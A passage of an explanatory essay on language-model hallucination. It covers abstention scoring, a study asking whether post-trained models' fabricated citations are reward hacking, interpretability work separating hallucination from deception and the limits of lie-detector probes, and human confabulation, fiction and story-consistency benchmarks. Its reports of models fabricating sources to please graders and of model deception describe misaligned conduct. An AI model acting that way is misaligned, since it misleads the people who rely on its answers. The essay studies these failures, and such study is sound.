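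| Points lost per error | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question itself how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

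p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error loses 3 points, so an answer with 50% confidence has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At t = 0.9 an error loses 9 points. Some exams for people have used similar scoring, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

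The threshold has to be explicit because no single penalty suits every use. According to the MIT lecture notes, Anthropic used an evaluation in 2026 that deducts one point per error, which still favours guessing whenever a model is more than 50% confident. Guessing at that level of confidence may be fine for the meaning of an obscure abbreviation but not for the load an elevator can carry.

The notes also describe an experiment on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often when the prompt told them that abstaining would earn partial credit. The experimenters also tried asking each question twice and abstaining if the two answers disagreed. This reduced hallucination but also the number of right answers. It improved the models' net scores when the prompt stated the scoring rule and worsened them when it didn't.

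So current models can withhold answers more often than they usually do, and ordinary scoring gives developers little reason to make them. It is less certain that scoring caused the guessing. Running a benchmark doesn't train a model, and Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's web article that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers build models to do well on the tests others use to rank them. This is plausible, but they didn't train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results.

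### A study of fabricated citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of such an incentive in models that anyone can download. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. An answer with references looks well supported to a grader who doesn't check them, so training might favour references whether or not they exist. Naboulsi, who works at a company called Sparq, pre-registered the study by filing the predictions and planned analysis before querying any model.

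The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for works that don't exist. The study tested three model families, each as a base model and after each of three successive stages of post-training. On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% after the final stage.

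Naboulsi also varied the prompt while leaving the models unchanged. The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation across all three kinds of question.

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models' fabrication rate was 28 points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for a long answer.

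Only 5% to 21% of the base models' answers contained any citation, compared with 76% to 84% at the final stage, so the low figures for base models don't show that these models are more careful. When Naboulsi added three more model versions, the difference between the two changes fell to 41.5 points. One of the new versions, the base model of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, as post-trained models do, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

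The main prediction about post-training failed. If training had taught models to fabricate most readily when real works are hard to recall, fabrication should have risen most for those works, but it did not. With twelve versions, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

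Most of the rise had also taken place by the first stage of post-training, in which developers train the model on example answers. They train it on preferences and rewards later. Rewards alone therefore don't easily explain the rise, because learning from examples is closer to imitation. A model may learn from the examples that assistants answer questions and supply references, and then do the same when it has no real references. But the examples could reflect an incentive too, if whoever chose them preferred answers that looked well sourced.

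Naboulsi then trained a simple judge on surface features of citations, without information about which citations were real. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance. A grader that doesn't check whether citations are real would therefore reward the models that fabricate more, because they cite more.

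Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. Fabrication could also be a side effect of post-trained models following instructions better, since a model that obeys a request for sources without being able to check them will make some up. Someone would have to change the reward during training to tell the two explanations apart.

The percentages are rough. A language model with web search classified many of the harder cases, and the standards applied shifted partway through the study. In a blind check of 150 citations, the procedure caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels for this check. The models tested had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

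### What happens inside the model

Training a model to abstain would be easier if its internal activity already indicated when it lacks the facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders, which separate that activity into many features. They asked about films, cities, players and songs, and found some features that indicated the model recognised a name and others that indicated it didn't. These features also influenced whether the model refused to answer.

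Anthropic described a similar mechanism in 2025, in which features for known entities switch off the model's default refusal to answer. On this account, the risk of hallucination comes from half-familiar names. Such a name may be common enough in the training data to switch off the refusal, even though the model has learned few facts about it.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found the recognition pattern again in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Given one known and one unknown name, the best single feature ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Ghost Tracks* offers preliminary evidence that one feature tends to dominate when a model's output is factual, while several features compete when it hallucinates. We would expect a pattern like this if the model were guessing.

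A stronger claim is that models are lying when they hallucinate. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, asserts that features related to deception are active during hallucination, so the model "fails an AI lie detector test". Alexander compares the model to a student who bluffs in an exam. He originally called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends persuaded him to change the title because a model that guesses has no better answer to conceal.

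Alexander doesn't name a study, but he may mean an experiment he described in an earlier essay, *The Road To Honest AI*. A team that included Dan Hendrycks compared a model's internal activity when it told the truth with its activity when it lied, and extracted a pattern that could serve as a makeshift lie detector. Such a detector may also respond to falsehood or uncertainty, in which case it would go off when the model makes an honest but bad guess.

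More direct evidence suggests that hallucination and deception differ. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) reports classifiers that distinguished the two from a model's internal activity with 81% accuracy. Altering that activity while the model was running switched outputs between correct and deceptive in roughly 30% to 50% of cases, but didn't work comparably on hallucinations. This makes sense if a model has the right answer available when it deceives but not when it hallucinates.

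Lie detectors are also unreliable. The one in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* sometimes flagged honest answers as deceptive. Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog that detectors in earlier research failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, add that any detector is hard to test because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

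Naboulsi found the same problem with citations. A detector trained on one small model's internal activity to separate true from false general statements did no better than chance at separating the model's real citations from its fabricated ones. When comparing a fabricated citation with a real one, a detector trained on citations picked out the fabricated one 89% of the time. So the model's internal activity carries information about which citations are fabricated, but this is not evidence that the model is trying to deceive anyone.

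### Ability or incentive?

Greater intelligence would not fix every hallucination. Even a superhuman system couldn't work out a stranger's birthday without any information, or decrypt a message if doing so would take more computation than anyone has. It could only recognise that it lacks the answer and say so. Recognising this is a fairly modest ability. Kalai and colleagues point out that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, and the work on recognition features suggests that existing models can already do part of it. Whether a model then abstains depends largely on how developers train it. Ending hallucinations about missing facts would therefore require better training methods more than greater capability, and it could happen before or after AI becomes powerful.

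Miscounted letters and faulty reasoning are different, because the information is available and the model fails to use it. Removing those errors, and the inventions that the internal signals miss, would take a more capable model. Even Naboulsi's citation detector ranked about one pair in nine in the wrong order, so a model that abstained whenever such a detector flagged a citation would still include some fabricated citations and withhold some real ones.

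## Do people do the same thing when they confabulate?

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as a voice that a patient hears in a silent room. A person who confabulates fills a gap in memory or in an explanation with something false, without intending to deceive anyone. Language models that work only with text have no senses, so "confabulation" seems the better word when a model invents a court case. The word also suggests an argument against the claim that hallucination must be eliminated before AI becomes powerful, because people confabulate and are still intelligent.

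The medical sense of hallucination fits speech-recognition software better. OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recordings into text, sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording is silent or the speech is unclear. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) compares this with hearing voices, since people who hear voices are also more likely to hear words in ambiguous noise. The paper adds that only the outputs are alike, because the software doesn't experience sound.

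### Filling gaps in memory

The most extreme confabulation occurs in people with severe memory loss. One cause is Korsakoff's syndrome, a permanent amnesia caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, Hilarius Bookbinder retells the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of William Thompson, a former grocer who remembered nothing for more than a few seconds. Within moments, Thompson mistook Sacks in turn for a customer at his deli counter, an old friend, the kosher butcher from next door and a car mechanic, without noticing that anything was wrong.

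Sacks may be an unreliable source, however, because in 2025 the journalist Rachel Aviv reported that his private journals describe parts of his books as "pure fabrications". The condition itself is not in doubt. De Boer and colleagues explain it as the failure of a part of memory that works like an editor, checking whether a retrieved memory fits with other memories and the task at hand. Without this check, patients say whatever comes to mind, often a real memory from the wrong time.

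Healthy people make milder errors of the same kind. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, gave participants lists of 12 related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". Each list left out the word that linked the others, in this case "sleep". When participants recalled a list straight afterwards, they included the missing word 40% of the time. The error resembles a language model's in that the context makes the false word very likely. But the experimenters designed the lists to cause it, so the 40% rate doesn't measure how often people misremember in ordinary life. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists and found that some misled 60% or more of participants, while others misled far fewer.

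*John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) examines a case outside the laboratory, from the Watergate scandal. Dean had been President Nixon's lawyer, and in June 1973 he told a Senate committee about dozens of meetings at which officials discussed covering up the White House's part in a burglary. His opening statement was 245 pages long, and some writers called him a human tape recorder. The committee then learned that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in his office. Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two of those conversations.

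Dean testified that on 15 September 1972 Nixon asked him to sit down and praised his work on the case. He also testified that he had warned that the affair might one day unravel. Neisser found that "hardly a word" of this account was true. Nixon did compliment Dean, but later in the meeting and in different words. Dean gave no warning and predicted that nothing would "come crashing down". Neisser thinks Dean was trying to be truthful but had come to remember the meeting as he wished it had gone.

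Dean was much more accurate about the first hour of a meeting on 21 March 1973, when he delivered a report he had prepared. But he moved Nixon's memorable remarks about raising a million dollars in hush money to a meeting eight days earlier. He was still right about what mattered most. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and the senior officials Dean had named went to prison.

Dean's errors therefore differ from a typical fake citation. He distorted a real conversation that he had been present for, but his account was still true about the people in it. A model that invents a precedent may also get the general legal principle right, but there is no real case to trace the citation back to.

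### Filling gaps in explanation

People also make up reasons for what they do. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain. Experimenters can then show a picture to the right half alone, while speech depends mostly on the left. A patient shown a picture of naked people this way may giggle and, when asked why, reply that the doctor asks funny questions. Michael Gazzaniga, who studied these patients in the 1970s, called the left half an "interpreter" because it explains behaviour without having access to its real cause.

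These patients are few and their brains are unusual, but healthy people can do something similar. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed.

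Three raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, then scored them for certainty, detail and emotion. The scores showed no difference between the reasons people gave for faces they had chosen and those they gave for faces they had rejected. Some reasons could not have been the real ones, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman cited dark hair. But a few participants cited a feature of their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many others gave reasons general enough to apply to either face, so not every explanation after a swap was clearly invented.

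Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found a similar result with jam and tea. Participants chose between two samples. The experimenters then secretly swapped the samples, and participants tasted or smelled the one they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

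A swapped photograph is rather like the question about Napoleon's South African campaign, since both prompt an explanation of something that never happened. People and models sometimes even make the same mistake on the same question. In an example from de Boer and colleagues, both may confidently answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

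### The dispute over the name

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, recommend "confabulation" because a model makes things up rather than seeing something that isn't there. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers the same word because people constantly confabulate too. Smith and colleagues also liken a language model to a brain's left hemisphere without the right one, with a human supervisor standing in for the missing half. The analogy is not evidence that the two work alike. The clinical definition of confabulation also refers to false memories, and it is debatable whether a model that has never experienced anything has memories that could be false.

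Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, borrow the word "confabulation" but use it more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they can change when someone repeats the question. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C and sometimes named a different variant, KRAS G12D. Their definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong. It is useful because researchers can look for arbitrary answers without knowing the right one, by asking the question several times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning.

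*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 article by the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, applies Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit to language models. Under that definition, a liar knows the truth and hides it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Hilarius Bookbinder objects that bullshit could be as disconnected as sentences read at random from library books, whereas a model's errors are orderly attempts to fit information together. But Frankfurt defines bullshit by indifference to truth, and a practised bullshitter can be very orderly. A better objection is that a model's internal activity partly reflects whether it recognises a name, and this affects whether it answers. The label also covers any true statements a model produces with the same indifference, so it is little use for counting errors.

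Scott Alexander, in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, prefers to call hallucinations guesses. At school he always filled in an answer on multiple-choice tests, since wrong guesses weren't penalized. Yet he never wrote "Thomas Edison" when he didn't know who had invented something, though he estimates it would have been right about one time in ten. He would have been even less willing to write a fake essay on the cotton gin that cited a historian called John Smith. He remembers one classmate who tried something similar in a presentation, and it was embarrassing enough to explain why others didn't. A model feels no such embarrassment, and its training rewards it for guessing because guesses are occasionally right.

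These names refer to different things, as three cases show. DeepSeek gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data repeats it every time. Dean gave almost the same account of the September meeting twice.

| Name | DeepSeek's dates | Learned misconception | Dean's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation in the medical sense | Yes, by analogy | No, the model is misinformed | Yes, in a mild form |
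| Arbitrary error | Yes | No | No, it hardly changed |
| Bullshit | Yes | Yes | No, he cared whether it was true |
| Shameless guess | Yes | No | No, he thought he remembered |

A psychologist would therefore call Dean's testimony a confabulation, but it isn't one in the sense Farquhar and colleagues use. Anyone who argues from human confabulation to AI has to keep to one meaning.

Some writers would drop psychological labels. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) criticises the metaphors of hallucination, confabulation and bullshitting. Aarhus University's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* summarises an article that calls "hallucination" potentially stigmatising and suggests terms from logic, such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization". These terms are more precise when a model reasons badly, but they don't describe a made-up birthday very well.

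### Does human fallibility settle the matter?

The argument from human fallibility is that people confabulate and are still generally intelligent, so a system doesn't have to be free of confabulation to be generally intelligent.

Like Amodei's version, this argument works against a demand for perfection but not against the pass mark that Hendrycks and colleagues set. It also applies to transformative AI, since the people who made the industrial revolution had ordinary human memories. But it doesn't show that people can get things done however much they confabulate. Thompson, as Sacks describes him, could not have gone back to running his shop. If models confabulated as he did, the human evidence would support the prerequisite claim.

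Marcus rejects the comparison because human and machine errors have different causes. People say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think or suffer from a mental disorder. A language model, he argues, produces true and false statements by the same statistical process and never checks either. He adds that the aim of AGI is not to recreate humans with all their faults. De Boer and colleagues agree that the mechanisms differ fundamentally and that the similarity is mainly in behaviour.

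Marcus's objection doesn't refute the short argument, which needs only one example of intelligence and confabulation together, whatever causes the confabulation. He does show that we can't assume a model's errors will be as harmless as ours. But his description of the machine is too sweeping, because models that search the web or work through a problem before answering can check some of what they produce, though not reliably.

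A more troublesome difference is that healthy people usually notice when they don't know something. Most would say they had no idea if asked for a stranger's birthday. Even Dean answered "I can't recall it" when a senator pressed him on whether Nixon had said that nobody in the White House had been indicted. This sense of not knowing is far from perfect. A few minutes later Dean repeatedly insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that is not in the transcript. The participants who explained their preference for a face they had rejected didn't notice a gap either. But in these cases something misled people, such as a related word, a swapped photograph or an account they had already given, whereas a model may invent a date without any such prompting.

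People also seldom invent whole references. Alexander's only evidence for this is his own schooldays, but it fits the experiments, in which healthy people mostly altered or misplaced something real. Post-trained models, however, fabricated citations in a large share of their answers in Naboulsi's study, so they resemble amnesiac patients more than healthy people. The difference matters in practice because an investigator can still reach the truth from a distorted memory, such as Dean's, but wastes time on a fictitious source.

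Alexander attributes the difference to social consequences. A student who cites a non-existent historian risks ridicule, and a professional who does so can lose the trust of colleagues and clients. Current models face no such consequences, although their developers might. Alexander's students who left a blank had more to lose than a model that guesses, but they weren't necessarily more intelligent. Developers could try to reproduce the students' incentive by penalising wrong answers in training.

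Another objection is that combining answers from several copies of a model may reduce errors less than combining answers from several people. Suppose five advisers each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of one another. The majority will be wrong on fewer than 1% of questions. If the advisers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong on 10%, the same as a single adviser.

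This objection is strong for errors that a model makes consistently but weaker for arbitrary ones, because copies that guess will often guess differently, and comparing their answers can expose the errors. People don't err independently either. If a word list leads 60% of participants to remember a word that wasn't on it, a majority vote among five of them will endorse that word about 68% of the time. So a group of people is safer than a group of copies only to the extent that its members know different things or make different mistakes.

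### Do models make things up less often than people?

Amodei's remark that models may hallucinate less than people would strengthen the argument from human fallibility considerably if it were true. But there is no agreed way to measure it. One difficulty is how to treat abstention. Imagine that a model and a person each face the same 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 answers given |
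|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 81 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Person | 16 | 4 | 80 | 4 | 20 |

The person makes fewer false statements in total, but a larger share of the model's answers are correct, so either could be said to hallucinate less, depending on the measure. The model also has far more knowledge, which is a separate advantage from hallucinating less.

With longer answers, we also have to decide whether to count errors in every sentence or only in the central claim. Judged sentence by sentence, Dean's account of how the September meeting opened was almost entirely false, but his central claim, that Nixon knew about the cover-up, was true. The same question arises when a model writing a scientist's biography gets her discoveries right but makes up her university.

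The human experiments don't supply a baseline either. Researchers chose word lists and staged swaps because these would expose errors, much as testers choose obscure questions for models. Comparing the 40% rate of false recall with a model's 26% of wrong answers on SimpleQA would be meaningless, since the people were recalling a list they had just studied and the model was answering trivia questions.

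Khoja and Hiscott compare Anthropic's models with people on more nearly equal terms, but they use only SimpleQA, so their results don't show whether people or models would do better at summarising a contract or recalling a meeting. De Boer and colleagues (2026) compare the kinds of error people and models make, not how often each makes them on a shared task. A fair test would give both the same questions, the same sources and the same penalty for a wrong answer.

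## When is invented detail fiction, and when is it hallucination?

Yudkowsky and Soares's imitation of a legal brief includes a fictitious case, Carson v. Haddonfield, in which a court ruled on police officers who had pepper-sprayed jaywalkers. A novelist could describe this case harmlessly, but a lawyer who cited it in a real brief would be in trouble, because she would be vouching that it was real and the novelist would not. Philosophers have tried to define this difference, and their accounts help show which of a language model's inventions are faults.

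### Pretending to assert something

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) compares a New York Times report on property taxes with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a lieutenant potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. The reporter is making assertions, and on Searle's account this commits her to their truth and to believing them. She must also be able to give evidence or reasons for them, and they shouldn't already be obvious to everyone.

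The lawyer who cites Carson v. Haddonfield is making a false claim, since there was no such case, and she has no evidence for it, since she can't produce the ruling. She is lying if she made up the citation herself, but not if she copied it from a chatbot and believed it was real.

Murdoch has none of these obligations. Searle says she pretends to make assertions without trying to deceive anyone, as someone playing charades might pretend to be President Nixon. Pretending to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service would be deception. Her words keep their usual meanings, but she and her readers share a convention that suspends the usual commitments, and a reader who didn't know the convention would take the novel for lies.

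Searle adds that nothing in the wording of a text makes it fiction, because a novelist can write any sentence that a reporter can. Falsity doesn't make it fiction either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out, a physics textbook with a mistake isn't fiction, and a historical novel would still be fiction if everything its author made up turned out to have happened. Similarly, if a model guesses a stranger's birthday and happens to be right, its answer is still a poor assertion, because the model had no grounds for it.

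Searle's account is hard to apply to models because it depends on the author's intentions, and it is doubtful whether a model has any. Pretending may also require awareness. The encyclopedia quotes the psychologist Lillard, who argues that a pretender has to be aware of both the actual situation and the imagined one, and is otherwise mistaken. A model that can't tell a remembered case from an invented one wouldn't be pretending in this sense, even while writing a story.

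### Make-believe

Kendall Walton's account, which starts from children's games, requires less of the author. If children playing in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump hidden under leaves is a bear in the game even before anyone finds it. The stumps are props, which *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism* (Walton, 2013) defines as real things that make statements true in the make-believe world. A novel is also a prop, since its text determines what readers are supposed to imagine. Walton notes in *Mimesis as Makebelieve* that imagining is independent of truth and belief.

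For Walton, a text is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe. He accepts that even natural cracks in a rock could be fiction, so a machine with no intentions could also produce it, provided people use the text as a prop. Critics object that this definition is too broad, because a vividly written history also makes readers imagine things and is still a history. This would be a serious problem with chatbots, because a gripping but false account of a real trial might count as fiction even though the person who asked for it wanted to know what happened.

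Gregory Currie and others hold that a text is fiction only if its author intends readers to make believe what it says. With a chatbot, the nearest substitute for that intention is the user's request and anything in the answer that indicates how to take it.

"Jimmy's World" shows why the way a text is presented matters more than how it was made. Janet Cooke wrote the article for the Washington Post in 1980 and won a Pulitzer Prize, which she returned after much of the story was found to be invented. The philosopher Harry Deutsch, who defines fiction as making up stories, calls the article fiction masquerading as fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can instead count as non-fiction under accounts based on what the author asserts, because Cooke presented it as a report. The second classification suits hallucination better, because a fake citation in a legal brief is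 a false report, and calling it fiction would make it sound more innocent than it is.

### Being right about a story

People can also make true or false statements about a story. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, analyses these using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On his analysis, a statement is true in a story if it is true in the worlds most like ours where someone tells the story as known fact. (Another version uses the worlds most like what the author's community believed ours to be.) Conan Doyle never mentions how many nostrils Sherlock Holmes has, but it is true in the stories that he has two, because a world where he had three would differ from ours more than the stories require.

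Suppose, then, that someone asks a model which case the lawyer in the novel cites. "Carson v. Haddonfield" is correct, although the case never existed. If the model answers "Jones v. Parmley", it has hallucinated, although that case is real. The sentence about Carson v. Haddonfield has to meet a different standard in each setting:

| Where the sentence appears | What would make it a mistake |
|---|---|
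| A legal brief | The case doesn't exist |
| A novel | The sentence conflicts with the rest of the story |
| A summary of the novel | The novel doesn't mention the case |

### What did the user ask for?

It is often unclear whether to judge a model's invented details as fiction or as hallucination. One prompt introduced a blog post about language models, titled "The Future Of NLP", and asked what the post said about the history of the field, but didn't include the post. A model answered that the post mentions how rapidly the field has evolved over the past few decades and describes uses such as machine translation.

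This is reasonable for a base model, which only continues documents. Its training data probably contain many pages where the questions and answers refer to a real post whose text is missing, either because it was in an image or because software stripped it out. Some people would also read the prompt as an invitation to make the post up. Users call the answer a hallucination because they often rely on models to answer questions about documents, and an invented document is useless for that. The same answer would have been fine if the prompt had asked what such a post might say.

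This error should be easier to prevent than a wrong birthday, since the prompt contains everything the model needs to avoid it. An assistant could reply that it has received only a title. Copying a passage from the prompt also requires quite different internal computation from inventing one, so there is probably a signal that training could use.

Role play raises the same problem. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes getting ChatGPT to review non-existent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. The reviews were confident, though a truthful character might be expected to admit that he had never heard of the film. The post's explanation is that people who haven't seen a film rarely say so online, which is much like the explanation for fake citations.

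Several readers replied that the request implied the film existed. If someone asks what Spock from *Star Trek* would say in a review of "Warp Drives for Dummies", they expect the model to make up the book's contents. The readers are right about the reviews, which are fiction on any of these accounts. But ChatGPT also compared two imaginary websites in detail, after attempts to make it describe just one had failed. Nobody had asked for a character or a story, so the comparison was a hallucination.

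Playing a part differs from stating a falsehood in good faith. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) discusses a song in which a one-eyed stockman called Ugly Dave boasts that he is the best at everything. Dave is lying, but the singer isn't. Similarly, a model playing a crooked lawyer can cite the invented case Carson v. Haddonfield to an imaginary judge without doing anything wrong. But if a user tells the model to act as her lawyer and find a precedent for tomorrow's hearing, she needs a real case, even though she has given the model a role. Training a model to stay in character wouldn't teach it to tell these requests apart.

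In *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Ted Selker distinguishes fantasies, which are possibilities in an imaginary world, from confabulations, which fill the spaces between known facts with plausible connections. He thinks mistakes often come from the tone users request, and that curious users provoke them with dubious questions. Giving users some of the blame is fair when testers deliberately ask trick questions, but not when someone asks about Napoleon's South African campaign without knowing that there wasn't one.

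Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in December 2023. He called language models "dream machines" and said that hallucination is, in a sense, all they do. In his account, a prompt starts the dream, the result is usually useful, and people call it a hallucination only when it is false. This describes well how models generate text, since they draw tokens in the same way whether the result is true or false. But Murdoch and the reporter also used the same language and much the same grammar, and how a text was generated doesn't settle whether a reader is entitled to rely on it.

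### Mistakes inside a story

Searle tests what a storyteller is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake in writing about a Dr Watson who never existed, but he would have made one if Holmes had gone from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route. The commitments vary with the genre. A trip to an invisible planet in a microsecond is acceptable in Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five* but would be absurd in a Holmes story.

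A story can also contradict itself. Watson has a single war wound, but it is in his shoulder in one passage and his leg in another. Lewis concludes that it is true in the stories that Watson was wounded in the shoulder, and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both. Readers evidently tolerate such a slip. In a model's output, it resembles an intrinsic hallucination, with the earlier part of the story as the source that the later part contradicts.

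Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured how often models make such slips. They gave each model 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's o4-mini model to look for contradictions. In one story, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone. In another, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his records and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average story length in words |
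|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 |

GPT-5 made about one detected error for every eleven stories. GPT-4o made about as many per story, but its stories were a seventh as long. Errors of fact and timing were the most common. The contradictions tended to appear around the middle of a story and conflict with something in the first third. When a model contradicted itself about geography, the two passages were on average 31% of the story apart, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story.

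The true error rates are probably higher than those in the table. To test the checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. It found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. If it does equally well on errors that models make naturally, the true rates are about 60% higher than the reported ones. Two professional web novelists found only 17% of the planted errors, but they read all 200 stories within two days for a dollar each, so they may not have read closely.

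Some of the reported errors may be deliberate. In one of the paper's examples, a shy schoolgirl suddenly announces to her class that she is the most amazing student there. The checker flags this as a contradiction, but the story describes her classmates as completely surprised, so it could just as well be a plot twist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recognise surprise endings or information that an author holds back on purpose.

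They also examined two versions of the open model Qwen3 and found that the model's uncertainty about the next token was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. Their inference that the model "does not err unknowingly" is too strong. Uncertainty can also be high because there are many good ways to phrase the same thing, and names and dates in a story are hard to predict even when they are consistent. The signal could still help identify passages to check again.

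All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But *ConWriter* (August 2026), a paper on a system for keeping long stories consistent, reports that strong commercial models still become inconsistent. However, some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long, although the paper warns that extra length can lower the rate when there are few errors.

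A consistent story can still mislead readers about the real world. García-Carpintero cites Gendler's argument that readers infer facts about the actual world from realistic genres, such as historical novels. Lewis warns that fiction can spread error in this way when the author is mistaken or exploits readers' trust. If a model wrote a novel in which a real judge took a bribe in Carson v. Haddonfield, readers might guess that the case was invented but still believe that the judge took a bribe.

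### Does suppressing hallucination suppress invention?

If hallucination and invention came from the same process, developers might be unable to reduce one without reducing the other. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected to find this. They applied three methods of reducing hallucination to models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters:

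- In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the draft, answers them and then revises.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers, or DoLa, compares the prediction from the model's last layer of processing with the prediction from an earlier layer, and favours tokens that gained probability in between.
- Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt.

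The models then solved programming problems under growing restrictions on which techniques they could use, and some also wrote stories under up to 39 constraints. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish convergent creativity, solving the problem within the rules, from divergent creativity, producing varied or unusual ideas. They measured divergent creativity in programming as the share of a solution's techniques that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem, and in stories by how rarely sequences of two to four words were repeated.

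The methods hardly affected convergent creativity. Their effects on divergent creativity differed:

| Method | Change in programming | Change in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5%, mostly up | About +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly down | About −2% to −8% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, no clear direction | Not tested |

So measures against hallucination don't always reduce variety. DoLa may reduce it because it works against the early layers, whose activity was more closely related to creative output than that of later layers. When Banerjee and colleagues strengthened the layers most associated with creativity and weakened those least associated with it, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall.

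This evidence is limited, though, because the paper doesn't report how much each method reduced hallucination, so we can't tell how much creativity is lost for a given reduction. Chain of Verification may increase variety simply because the model revises its work. Also, a dull plot told in varied language would score well on the measure used for stories, so a study of how inventive the plots were might get a different result.

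### Marking what is invented

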